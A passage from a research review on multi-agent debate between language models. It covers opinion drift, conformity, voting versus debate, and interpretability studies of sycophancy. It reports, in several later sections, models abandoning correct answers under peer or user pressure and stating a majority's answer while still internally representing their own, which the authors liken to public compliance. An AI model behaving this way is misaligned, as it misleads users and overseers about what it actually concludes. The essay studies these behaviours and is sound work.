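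A model's end point depends partly on its partner. In mixed pairs, the two models' end points were on average 24% closer together than the same models' end points in self-play. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash came no closer. Some of this convergence is unsurprising, since two models in the same conversation write about the same points, while self-play end points come from separate conversations.

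Models also picked up style from their partners. They commented on the conversation more when they debated with Claude Haiku than in self-play. But a model can pick up a partner's style without accepting its reasons, so testing whether opinions change because of what other agents say requires different controls.

An accurate remark about a conversation does not necessarily show that a model understood it. In a debate on banning phones, Claude Haiku wrote that it and Gemini Flash Lite had moved from debating to solving a problem together, and asked whether they had really tested their consensus. This description was accurate, but so was PARRY's complaint that DOCTOR kept repeating itself. Claude Haiku often writes such comments, and most of these debates become more agreeable over time, so a remark about easy consensus would often fit even if the model had not followed the discussion. To test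 this, researchers could pair Claude Haiku with an agent that never concedes. If it still wrote about a growing consensus, its remark would be no better evidence of understanding than PARRY's complaint.

Even so, the debates show that newer models can stay coherent over many turns, which the programs of 1972 could not do. PARRY soon ran out of things to say about horse racing. The models in Ko and Geiping's study wrote grammatical and mostly relevant replies on 20 unrelated topics and took up points that the other agent had made, often for many turns before becoming repetitive. GPT-2, in its comments on Betz's puzzles, often just repeated a sentence. This coherence lets a model follow a long argument, but a model can have it without judging whether the argument is any good.

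### Teamwork with a checkable product

Teamwork between agents, unlike a debate about school uniforms, can produce a proof that the computer program Lean can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is greater than 2. The agents followed a simplified version of the first correct proof, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995, and the difficulty was spelling out every step for the computer. They wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems.

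This work certainly made progress, because Lean accepted the result. It also required coordination. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could see which pieces still needed a proof. A researcher occasionally told the agents what to do first.

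The switch to Prove2Me changed several things at once, so the exchange between the agents may not be what made the difference. The platform also gave the agents a shared record of the project, made it faster to check their proofs, and let them search for theorems that others had already proved. The failed attempts also supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, did a second run without the platform or the researcher. They gave 1,000 agents a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem, and instructed one agent to lead and the other 999 to help. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens, and the new proof was one-seventh as long.

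This shows that the agents could organise the work with much simpler tools. It does not show how much they gained from communicating, because the model was newer, the team was much larger, and the agents started with 47 proved results from the earlier project. Lean checks only the finished proof, so its result would be the same if a single agent had written every line. To measure how much communication contributed, researchers would need runs with the same model, starting material and number of tokens. In some runs, the agents would not see each other's notes, and in others they would see neither the notes nor each other's finished proofs.

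Even a large difference between such runs could come from dividing up the work. An agent that builds on another agent's theorem doesn't have to judge the proof, since Lean has already checked it. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The participants in a debate on drug policy are peers of this kind, and they have to judge one another's arguments without Lean.

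## Do debating models change their views because of what the others say?

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran debates with six models, then repeated them with the same agents but hid what the other speakers had written. The agents changed sides almost as often in the second version as in the first.

Jang and colleagues wanted to know whether simulated citizens could stand in for a real public. They instructed each agent to answer as a fictional Korean with a specific age, region, education, occupation and short life story. The questions came from national surveys on the environment and the low birth rate. Each question offered two positions, such as prioritizing the environment or prioritizing economic growth.

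Six agents, three on each side, debated for three rounds. Each agent spoke once per round, after reading the whole transcript so far. Before the debate and after every round, the researchers privately asked each agent which position it was closer to. They kept the answers out of the transcript, so the agents could influence one another only through their speeches.

In the second version, called a sealed monologue, the same agents spoke for three rounds and answered the same private questions, but each saw only its own earlier speeches. If agents change sides because of what the others say, the sealed agents should change sides less often than the debating agents or end up with different positions.

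### Debates with the other speakers removed

Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides during the debates. On six of the seven questions where rooms started evenly split, a clear majority emerged. But the sealed agents, which produced monologues, moved in much the same way. Across the six models, 41–50% of agents changed sides in debates and 39–44% in monologues. In five of the models, the average number of agents on each side at the end was nearly the same in both versions, with a margin of error of less than half an agent per room. In the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the debates shifted the result by between 0.16 and 0.68 agents.

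Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so Jang and colleagues also compared the results room by room. They repeated the monologues to measure how much two runs differ by chance. Suppose a room ends with four agents on the first position after a debate, two after a monologue and three after a repeat of the monologue. The debate differs from the first monologue by two agents, and the two monologues differ by one, so the other speakers account for the remaining difference of one agent.

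The excess averaged 0.32 agents per room for GPT-6-sol, the OpenAI model that Jang and colleagues studied most closely. For the other models, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.59. The table gives GPT-6-sol's results for each question.

| First of the two positions | Agents on it after the debate (of six) | After the monologue | Excess due to the other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 | −0.05 |
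| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.20 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| Renewable energy before recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Childcare support before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 | 0.25 |
| Tax benefits before cash support for families | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Easier home loans before reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 | 0.30 |

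More than half of the total excess comes from the question about penalties for environmental damage, the only one on which GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens were divided before the debates, with 43% for stronger penalties. On most of the other questions, the model favored one side so strongly that nearly all the sealed agents ended up on that side anyway, which left little for the other speakers to change. The average of 0.32 may therefore understate how much agents can influence each other when the model has no strong leaning.

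The sealed agents seem to have moved towards one side because they wrote a speech and then read it, rather than simply because the researchers kept asking the question. When GPT-6-sol's agents answered again without speaking, 16% of the answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the debates were of higher quality than the monologues. Two models from other companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored GPT-6-sol's speeches on criteria that political scientists use for real debates. The monologues scored slightly higher on justification (2.15 against 1.95 out of 3), concern for the common good (1.43 against 1.34 out of 2) and respect (1.28 against 1.25 out of 2). Small differences in these scores mean little, since two of the researchers who scored a sample by hand often disagreed about justification. But the scores are no evidence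 that hearing the others' arguments improved an agent's own.

The debates did become more reciprocal. About 70% of speeches in the first round responded to a specific earlier point, compared with about 94% in the third. Agents can evidently respond to each other's points in their speeches without those points affecting their private answers.

### The pull of the model's own opinion

The final positions of GPT-6-sol's rooms depended little on their starting positions. On six of the seven questions, rooms ended close together whether all six agents began on one side, all six began on the other, or they were evenly split. With a related model, GPT-6-luna, all six agents switched to preferring more childcare support in the rooms where all had initially preferred a better school curriculum.

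Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) found a similar pull in older models. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, they staged debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". The third agent's ratings indicated which way the model leaned when it had no party to represent. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the third agent leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republican agent moved towards its position during the debate, whether or not the third agent took part. Even two Republican agents talking only to each other became more moderate, whereas people in like-minded groups often become more extreme.

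Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that their agents converged on scientifically accurate views, but that opinions fragmented when prompts gave the agents a confirmation bias. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that Republican agents drifted towards a neutral position in several models, while Democrat agents hardly moved.

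This drift does not by itself prove that agents ignore reasons. An agent instructed to doubt climate change may drop its doubts because the evidence for climate change is good, and would then be responding to reasons just as Betz hoped. Two experiments make this explanation less likely, at least for small models of that time.

In the first, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the model's leaning. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the 2,000 answers. When they repeated the debates with the agents' original instructions, the agents took climate change less seriously and illegal immigration more seriously. The evidence about climate change had not changed, so the shift came from the model's new leaning.

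The second experiment resembles Niven and Kao's mirrored test items. The agents in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* debated the ancient puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after all its parts are replaced one by one. In some runs, they discussed the statement that it does, and in others the statement that it doesn't. The 140 agents started with an even spread of opinions and came to agree with whichever statement they were given. The two conclusions can't both be right, so the researchers' wording must have influenced the outcome more than the arguments about the ship did.

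Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this pull against the influence of other agents. They had groups of 30 agents exchange posts about climate change, vaccines and gun control, and scored each post from −1 (against) to 1 (for). They then looked for the weights that best predicted an agent's next opinion from four things:

next opinion = *w*₁ × current opinion + *w*₂ × average opinion of the agents it hears + *w*₃ × starting opinion + *w*₄ × *b*

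The four weights add up to 1, and *b* is an opinion that all agents running on the same model share on that topic. For Qwen 3 on vaccines, the weights were about 0.61, 0.17, 0.00 and 0.22, and *b* was 0.49. Suppose an agent at −0.5 hears only agents who are also at −0.5. Its predicted next opinion is −0.28, so it becomes less opposed to vaccines even though all the others oppose them. If it hears only agents at 0.5, the prediction is −0.11. The other agents affect the result here, but the model's own opinion pulls the agent towards 0.49 whatever they say.

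The balance varied a great deal. On gun control, the weight of the other agents was only 0.004 for Llama 3.1 but 0.16 for Gemma 3, nearly as much as the weight of the shared opinion. Including *b* reduced the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%, while including starting opinions made almost no difference. Probine and colleagues caution that *b* may also reflect the prompts and the program that scored the posts. Their equation also defines influence by how far apart opinions are, so a weight above zero shows that agents affected one another but not that they did so with good arguments.

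### What an agent has already said

Jang and colleagues found that agents changed sides much less often when the prompt for the first speech included one line reminding each agent which side it was on. The reminder reduced the share of GPT-6-sol's agents that changed sides from 48% to zero. In the other five models, the share fell from 40–49% to between 1% and 15%.

The reminder appeared only in the first round, so it must have worked through what the agents went on to say. A separate test by Jang and colleagues supports this. Agents first argued for an assigned side, and none switched. When the researchers removed an agent's own speeches from the transcript before asking for its opinion, 47% of agents changed sides. Removing the speeches of another agent on the same side had no such effect.

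This could be a form of consistency that people have too, since someone who has just argued for a view in public may find it hard to abandon. A simpler possibility is that the language model just continues the text in line with the side the agent has taken, because the question about the agent's opinion comes after a transcript in which that agent supports one side. Jang and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right, and they also mention that the model may treat the reminder as an instruction.

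Under any of these explanations, a stable opinion is no better evidence of reasoning than a changing one. Agents that kept their positions because of the reminder still debated very well. Their speeches scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 in debates where agents changed sides, and they responded to each other's points more often.

### A comparison with a real public

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel received study materials and then deliberated for three days. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents for each model from the records of real respondents in the first survey, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

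The table shows what share of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction. For the last column, the researchers replaced the names of the plant and some other places with invented or general ones.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate, fictional names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% | 37% |
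| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% | 43% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but after the debate a majority of each model's agents wanted to halt it. The sealed monologues again ended within nine percentage points of the debates.

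Many panel members formed an opinion during the real deliberation, even though the panel's share stayed nearly constant. The proportion who were undecided fell from 36% at the start to 3% at the end. The committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so it is impossible to say how many people switched sides. The agents' debates were also much less substantial than the panel's three days with experts and moderators.

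Agents could also respond well to reasons and still reach a different conclusion from the Korean public. Comparing their conclusions with the public's is a fair test of whether agents can predict public opinion, which was Jang and colleagues' main interest. The comparison between debate and monologue is more relevant to whether agents respond to one another.

The fictional names help check whether memorised answers influenced the debates. When asked directly, all six models knew that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. Under the fictional names, no model came more than two points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away. Knowledge of the outcome therefore doesn't explain why the agents disagreed with the panel.

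In the same check, the new names lowered GPT-6-luna's support for resuming construction from 70% to 43% before any discussion, so none of this drop was a response to another agent's argument. Some of it may still be reasonable, because a model may know relevant facts about the real plant.

### The same argument from different speakers

Jang and colleagues then tested directly how much the speaker matters. After the agents read the summaries, each one received an argument against the side it had chosen. The researchers presented this argument in turn as the agent's own last speech, as an expert's, as another participant's, and with no source.

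Whether agents switched sides depended partly on who the argument was attributed to. Across the six models, 81–93% of agents switched when the argument was presented as their own last speech, and 10–57% switched when it was attributed to another participant. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to a participant than when the same argument had no source. For GPT-6-sol, 93% switched when the argument was presented as their own, 75% when it had no source, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant.

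The argument was identical in each case, so its content can't explain these differences. Some of them may still make sense. If a transcript shows that an agent has just argued for halting construction, the natural answer to a question about that agent's opinion is that it wants to halt construction. The 81–93% figure may therefore mean that the model read the agent's opinion off the transcript without being persuaded. The model gave the argument less weight when it came from a fellow participant than when it had no source, which is harder to justify.

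The test doesn't show whether the argument persuaded the agents who switched. Some would probably have changed their answer anyway, because simply asking again had changed 5–30% of answers in the policy debates. In most models, the share that switched for another participant falls within that range. Jang and colleagues also used only one version of each argument. They would have needed to present a weak argument for the same conclusion under the same labels to find out whether the argument's quality mattered.

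### Debate and voting on questions with right answers

Questions with known answers can show whether debate makes agents more accurate. But a group's majority answer can be more accurate than its members' individual answers even if the agents don't influence each other. If five agents each have a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 68% of the time.

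*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of majority voting from the effect of debate. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. In one condition, the researchers took a majority vote on the first answers. In the others, the copies read each other's answers and revised their own for two to five rounds before voting.

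A single Qwen2.5-7B agent got 72% right on average, compared with 77% for a vote without debate and 74% for the best form of debate. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70% respectively. Debate beat voting on some benchmarks, such as medical questions, where Qwen scored 82% with the best form of debate and 79% with voting alone. But most of the improvement over a single agent came from taking a vote among five answers.

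Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief consists of counts for each answer. Suppose an agent has three counts for A, the right answer, and two for B, so its belief in A is 3/5, or 0.6. It then hears a peer who says A with a probability of 0.6. If the peer says A, the agent adds a count for A and its belief rises to 4/6. If the peer says B, its belief falls to 3/6. The expected belief after hearing the peer is

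0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

An agent's belief will rise or fall in any particular debate, but on average it doesn't change. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that this property holds in every round if the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose responses it receives, itself included. Identical agents that all receive one another's responses meet this condition, as do agents that receive only their own.

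If the condition fails, the expected belief can change. A better-informed peer who says A with probability 0.9 would raise it to 0.9 × 4/6 + 0.1 × 3/6, or 0.65. A badly informed peer who says A with probability 0.3 would lower it to 0.55. In a mixed group, the gains and losses can cancel. Suppose two agents, each with five counts, believe A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, and both hear both answers. The first agent's expected belief rises to about 0.64 and the second's falls to about 0.86, but the average stays at 0.75. The condition can also fail when each agent hears only some of the others, because their beliefs then drift apart.

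In the theorem's model, an agent adds one count for every answer it hears, however good or bad the argument. The theorem therefore shows what would happen if agents only counted answers, but not whether real debating models do this. An agent that could recognise a valid argument would add more for a right answer with a good proof than for a wrong one with a bad proof, and its expected belief in the right answer would rise.

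Choi and colleagues support their model by tracking how often individual agents were right in each round. With Qwen, the share stayed at about 80% on medical questions from the first round of debate to the fifth, as the theorem predicts, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. These figures also leave out the answers that agents gave before the debate. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but after the first exchange the average was 54%. Unless the longer prompts caused this drop in some other way, reading one another's answers made the agents less accurate. That contradicts the prediction that beliefs stay the same on average, and it doesn't support the view that the agents recognised good arguments.

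To show how debate could help, Choi and colleagues changed the rules so that right answers would spread more easily. When agents adopted the majority's last answer 30% of the time, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 71% to 76%, still slightly below voting. When agents kept any right answer they gave, the average rose to 83%. This second rule requires the answer key and gives an agent several attempts at each question, so it doesn't correspond to any ability of the agents. But the result suggests that agents often gave right answers during the debates and then abandoned them.

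Debates between different models lose right answers too. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. In 686 cases the debate ended with two agents against one, and the lone agent was right in about a quarter of these. The other two had read the right answer and the reasoning for it but still kept a wrong one. A majority vote got 74.3% of all questions right, while always picking the right side of a split would have given 84.3%. The 686 splits don't include debates in which a lone agent with the right answer convinced the others, because those ended in agreement.

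### Knights, knaves and spies

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, looked for agents that were convinced by good reasoning. They used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. One puzzle has four players, Rachel, Violet, Olivia and Peter, and exactly one of them is a spy. Rachel says she and Violet have the same role, Violet says Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says exactly one of those two is telling the truth. In the solution, Rachel and Violet are both knights, so Olivia's statement is false. She is a knave, and Peter is the spy.

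Such puzzles suit the purpose because an agent can point out a definite mistake. If one agent proposes that all three women are knights, another can reply that Olivia's statement would then be false, which is impossible for a knight. Each of three agents first solved the whole puzzle alone. They then discussed the players one at a time, and after each discussion every agent could revise its answer for that player.

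After the debate, the share of four-player puzzles that an individual agent solved completely rose from 35% to 77%, and the share of eight-player puzzles rose from 23% to 45%. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the debate. But in their six controlled comparisons, they varied factors such as team size, the mix of models and the order of discussion, and never removed the other agents. Going through a puzzle again player by player would probably help an agent even if it worked alone. Having each agent do this without seeing what the others say would show how much of the gain depends on the other agents.

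In the records of individual discussions, agents that began in a majority with the right answer almost always kept it. Agents that began in a majority with the wrong answer corrected themselves in 34% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest rate of any model tested, and in 4% with the smaller Flash-Lite, the lowest. Such corrections were rare, but they contributed more to the final result than any other kind of change.

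Wu and colleagues conclude that pressure from the majority suppresses correction. That is plausible, but an agent in a wrong majority has also made the mistake itself and may be unable to recognize it. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep an agent's wrong answer fixed and vary how many others share it. Even then, they could not tell from the answers alone whether an agent that went along with the majority had lost the right answer internally or had only stopped giving it.

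The best evidence that debating models respond to reasons comes from comparing their answers with the quality of the arguments they saw. Wu and colleagues had a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, rate each argument for soundness on a scale from 1 to 4. Agents that changed or kept their answers in line with highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while the figure for agents that did not was usually below 55%. Following highly rated arguments predicted improvement better than any other feature of the debate process.

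This is what we would expect if agents recognised good reasoning, but it also has a less interesting explanation. Sound arguments usually have true conclusions, so an agent that follows one will usually be right, even if it does so because of the argument's confident tone or because it already agreed. The rating model may also have given higher marks to arguments whose conclusions it thought were correct. As with Betz's agents, a stricter test would compare a good and a bad argument for the same conclusion. Here, these could be a valid and an invalid argument of similar length and tone.

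### Being influenced and responding to reasons

The sealed monologue can't distinguish an agent that ignores the others from one that hears nothing new from them. Six copies of the same model can each think of most of the arguments the other five will make, even if their instructions give them different backgrounds. So even an agent that weighed every argument perfectly might reach the same conclusion alone as in a debate. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, prove that neither voting nor debate can provide more information than the agents' combined private knowledge. They add that models with similar training have little separate knowledge to contribute.

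Researchers could get around this by giving each agent a different fact about an invented case and asking a question they can answer only by combining what they tell one another. The test with different speakers already avoids part of the problem, because the argument was equally new to the agent under every label. The argument still influenced the agent less when it was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no source.

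There is good evidence that debating agents influence one another. In most of the models Jang and colleagues tested, the other speakers changed the result by more than chance would, especially on the question that divided the agents. It is less clear that they did so by giving good reasons. On policy questions, none of these experiments compared a good argument with a bad one for the same conclusion, and the strongest influences they found were the model's own leaning and the agent's own earlier words. The logic puzzles offer better evidence that good reasons matter, since agents tended to do well when they followed sound arguments, but this is still a correlation.

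## When a debating model changes its answer, what changes inside it?

An agent that joins a majority may have accepted the majority's answer, or it may only be stating it. Social psychologists call these private acceptance and public compliance, and they can often tell them apart in people by asking again in private. Jang and colleagues also questioned their agents privately. But a private answer is still text that the model writes with the whole debate in its prompt, so the agent could still be going along with the others.

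Researchers know an agent's private view if they assigned it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes groups of 20 agents in which 16 were instructed to disagree privately with the other four. Depending on the model, 64–94% conformed in public. Ordinary debates have no assigned private views, and their transcripts contain only what the agents state.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made debating agents choose an answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answers, 49–65% already chose the new answer at this point, depending on the model, compared with 13–35% of agents that changed their answers after reconsidering alone. The debating agents that had already switched may well have been persuaded as they read the messages. But the reasoning they wrote afterwards probably didn't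 cause the switch, so it is weak evidence of why they switched.

Different internal processes can also lead to very similar text. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three suspected kinds of sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with people ahead of the facts. The three kinds separated perfectly in the model's internal activity, but a program given only the text identified the right kind in 58% of cases. Some of that separation may come from the inputs, because each kind was strongest with different ones.

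### The country that nobody names

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. After the last layer, it converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers who can run the model themselves can read and change its activations, so most studies of this kind use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network.

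In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first tried to read an agent's answer directly from its activations. In a multiple-choice test, a coordinator told each agent which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. Ni and Zou therefore knew that the reported letter differed from the agent's own, but their method ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Since the method failed to detect a difference the researchers had created themselves, it can't show whether a majority has persuaded an agent.

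They then looked for a premise of the answer instead. Their main example works like this:

1. An agent names the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. It answers "Madrid".
2. Three scripted peers all say that the answer is Rome.
3. A moderator asks the agent to answer again.
4. Just before the agent's answer begins, the researchers look for Spain in the activations.

Spain is the link between the church and Madrid, though nobody in the conversation mentions it. Ni and Zou call such a link the bridge. If an agent says "Rome" while the model still represents Spain, the model is still computing a premise of the abandoned answer, Madrid.

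The example is easier to follow than most of the questions but isn't typical of the results. Three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals, and the fourth did so only 14 times. Most of the evidence comes from other questions, such as which country a person's birthplace is in, where the bridge is a city. Ni and Zou used only questions for which the model knew both steps and the final answer, about 3–9% of a large collection.

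They also pre-registered the study. Before collecting test data from a model, they recorded their hypotheses and the layers they would examine, which made it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They changed the rule for choosing layers from one model to another, but based each change on separate development questions.

### Looking for Spain

Ni and Zou used two methods to translate activations into words. The older one, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last layer. This often gives poor results, because earlier layers may encode the same information differently.

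The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a tiny change in the activations at a given layer would affect those after the last layer, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. If raising the first number at a middle layer by 1 typically raises the fifth number at the end by 3, the J-lens counts each unit of the first number as three units of the fifth. The logit lens converts the activations *h* directly into words, while the J-lens first multiplies them by *J*, the table of average effects. The correction is approximate, and in its basic form the method finds only concepts whose name is a single token.

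Both lenses rank every token in the model's vocabulary, which has 128,000 to 262,000 entries, depending on the model. Ni and Zou counted a bridge as present if part of its name was among the top 100 tokens. They applied the same test to a control entity, a bridge from an unrelated question that appears nowhere in the conversation. Countries might rank high just because the question is about a country, and the control shows how often that happens. If Spain made the top 100 in 90% of readings and Norway, the control, did in 5%, the score would be the difference, 0.85.

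The table gives the results for three unanimous peers. The scores are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in | Original bridge, J-lens | Original bridge, logit lens | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Original bridge, J-lens, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
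| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the models, then, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the bridge to their own original answer. The trace is often faint, though. If only the top 10 tokens count, the score falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. With no cut-off, the original bridge still ranked 3 to 25 times higher than the control, depending on the model.

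Giving in also changed every model internally. Ni and Zou compared agents that gave in with agents whose peers had agreed with them on the same questions. The score for agents that gave in was 89% of the score for the other agents in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

The trace appeared in all four models even when Ni and Zou replaced the agent's first answer, "Madrid", with "(answer submitted)" (see the last two columns of the table). With "Madrid" still in the prompt when the agent answered again, the model could have worked back from it to Spain. The model can therefore work out the bridge from the question while the agent repeats what its peers said.

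Hiding its earlier answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in 89% of the time, up from 8%. Its knowledge of the facts was the same in both versions, so its resistance when the answer was visible must have come mostly from seeing that answer. Jang and colleagues found the same kind of dependence on an agent's own words in policy debates. Llama, however, gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

### What the trace means

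Agents that say they agree with a majority can evidently be less persuaded than they sound. But Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a premise without believing it. The model might think of Spain whenever it reads about the Sagrada Familia, much as a person would, without retaining any view about the answer.

One of their checks counts against that simple explanation, because it shows that the question doesn't produce the trace by itself. When the agents answered alone, the scores were between 0.48 and 0.79. When a coordinator ordered them to state a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to at most 0.04 for the others, although the question was still in the prompt.

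The same check makes the trace harder to interpret as a sign of compliance. Agents that obey an order are the clearest case of public compliance without private acceptance, yet they left almost no trace in three of the models. An agent told what to say may not work out its own answer. So a missing trace isn't evidence that the peers persuaded an agent, and Llama's 0.03 doesn't show that its agents changed their minds.

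Ni and Zou also tested whether the premise could still affect the answer by strengthening the original bridge in the activations of agents that had given in. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for a control bridge. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Strengthening the original answer itself worked in all four models, so the technique could change what they said. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, and the evidence for the larger Qwen model is weak. They think the Qwen agents look like cases of public compliance, since their premise was both present and usable.

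The scripted peers in the main test gave no reasons, so the test shows only how agents respond to a majority. In two further versions, the peers gave a short argument. In one, they placed the Sagrada Familia in Italy and correctly added that Italy's capital is Rome. In the other, they placed it in Spain and claimed that Spain's capital is Rome. The first argument persuaded 8–97% of agents, depending on the model, and the second persuaded 0–24%. The agents' answers thus depended on what the peers said as well as on how many said it, though the second argument also named the correct country.

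In free debates between three copies of a model, only Llama agents dropped a right answer for a peer's wrong one often enough to analyze. The 29 agents that did so still represented the original bridge, with a score of 0.20. But in the first round after the agents read each other's answers, a vote based on activations was slightly less accurate than a vote on the stated answers in every model.

### When the correct answer disappears

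A user's wrong opinion can keep a model from developing a strong internal preference for the correct answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models chose the user's answer 64% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference in the early layers. A preference for the right answer developed later when the prompt contained no opinion, but it never became strong when the user's opinion was included. In that case, the user's answer dominated from about layer 19 of 32.

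Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) go further and say that the model's knowledge is erased. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the letter of the correct answer from a model's activations on medical questions. They then added a hint that a board-certified physician favoured a wrong answer. On questions where Gemma-2-9B followed the hint, the probe's accuracy in the late layers fell from over 90% to about 5%, below the 25% that guessing would give.

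A result that far below chance shows that the activations now point to the letter of the physician's option, but it doesn't show that the medical knowledge is gone. In one of the paper's examples, the model still had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it in its choice. Asked about a patient with untreated diabetes, it correctly reasoned that his bicarbonate would be low, then picked the physician's option, in which it is high.

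These findings are compatible with Ni and Zou's. Wang and Joswin and their colleagues looked for the answer letter. Ni and Zou had looked for it too, and failed to find it when they knew it differed from the reported one. Pressure may overwrite the answer the model is about to give but leave a premise intact.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, studied pressure from other models rather than from a user or physician. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently, and added arguments from three other models, all for the same wrong answer. Llama switched on 76% of the questions, and a probe for the correct letter again fell below chance. The researchers largely restored the right answer by copying activations from a run without the other models' arguments into a run with them. By varying which layer they copied, they traced the effect to layers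 14–18. Models that had only been pretrained were at least as vulnerable in most comparisons, so training on human preferences did not create the weakness.

Unlike the policy debates, their experiment also compared stronger and weaker arguments for the same conclusion. Llama switched its answer on 76% of the questions when its peers' arguments were strong and on 30% when they were deliberately weak. The model was therefore sensitive to something in the arguments, though perhaps to persuasive wording rather than soundness, since all of them supported a false answer. The gap shrank when the software presented the arguments as Llama's own earlier turns. Llama then switched on 98% of the questions with the strong arguments and 93% with the weak ones.

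A model can detect an error and still go along with it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked twelve models to judge proposed answers and, in separate trials, to solve the same problems with those answers in the prompt. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers they had rejected when asked to check them. So even if a model can evaluate a claim, that evaluation may not influence what it says in a debate.

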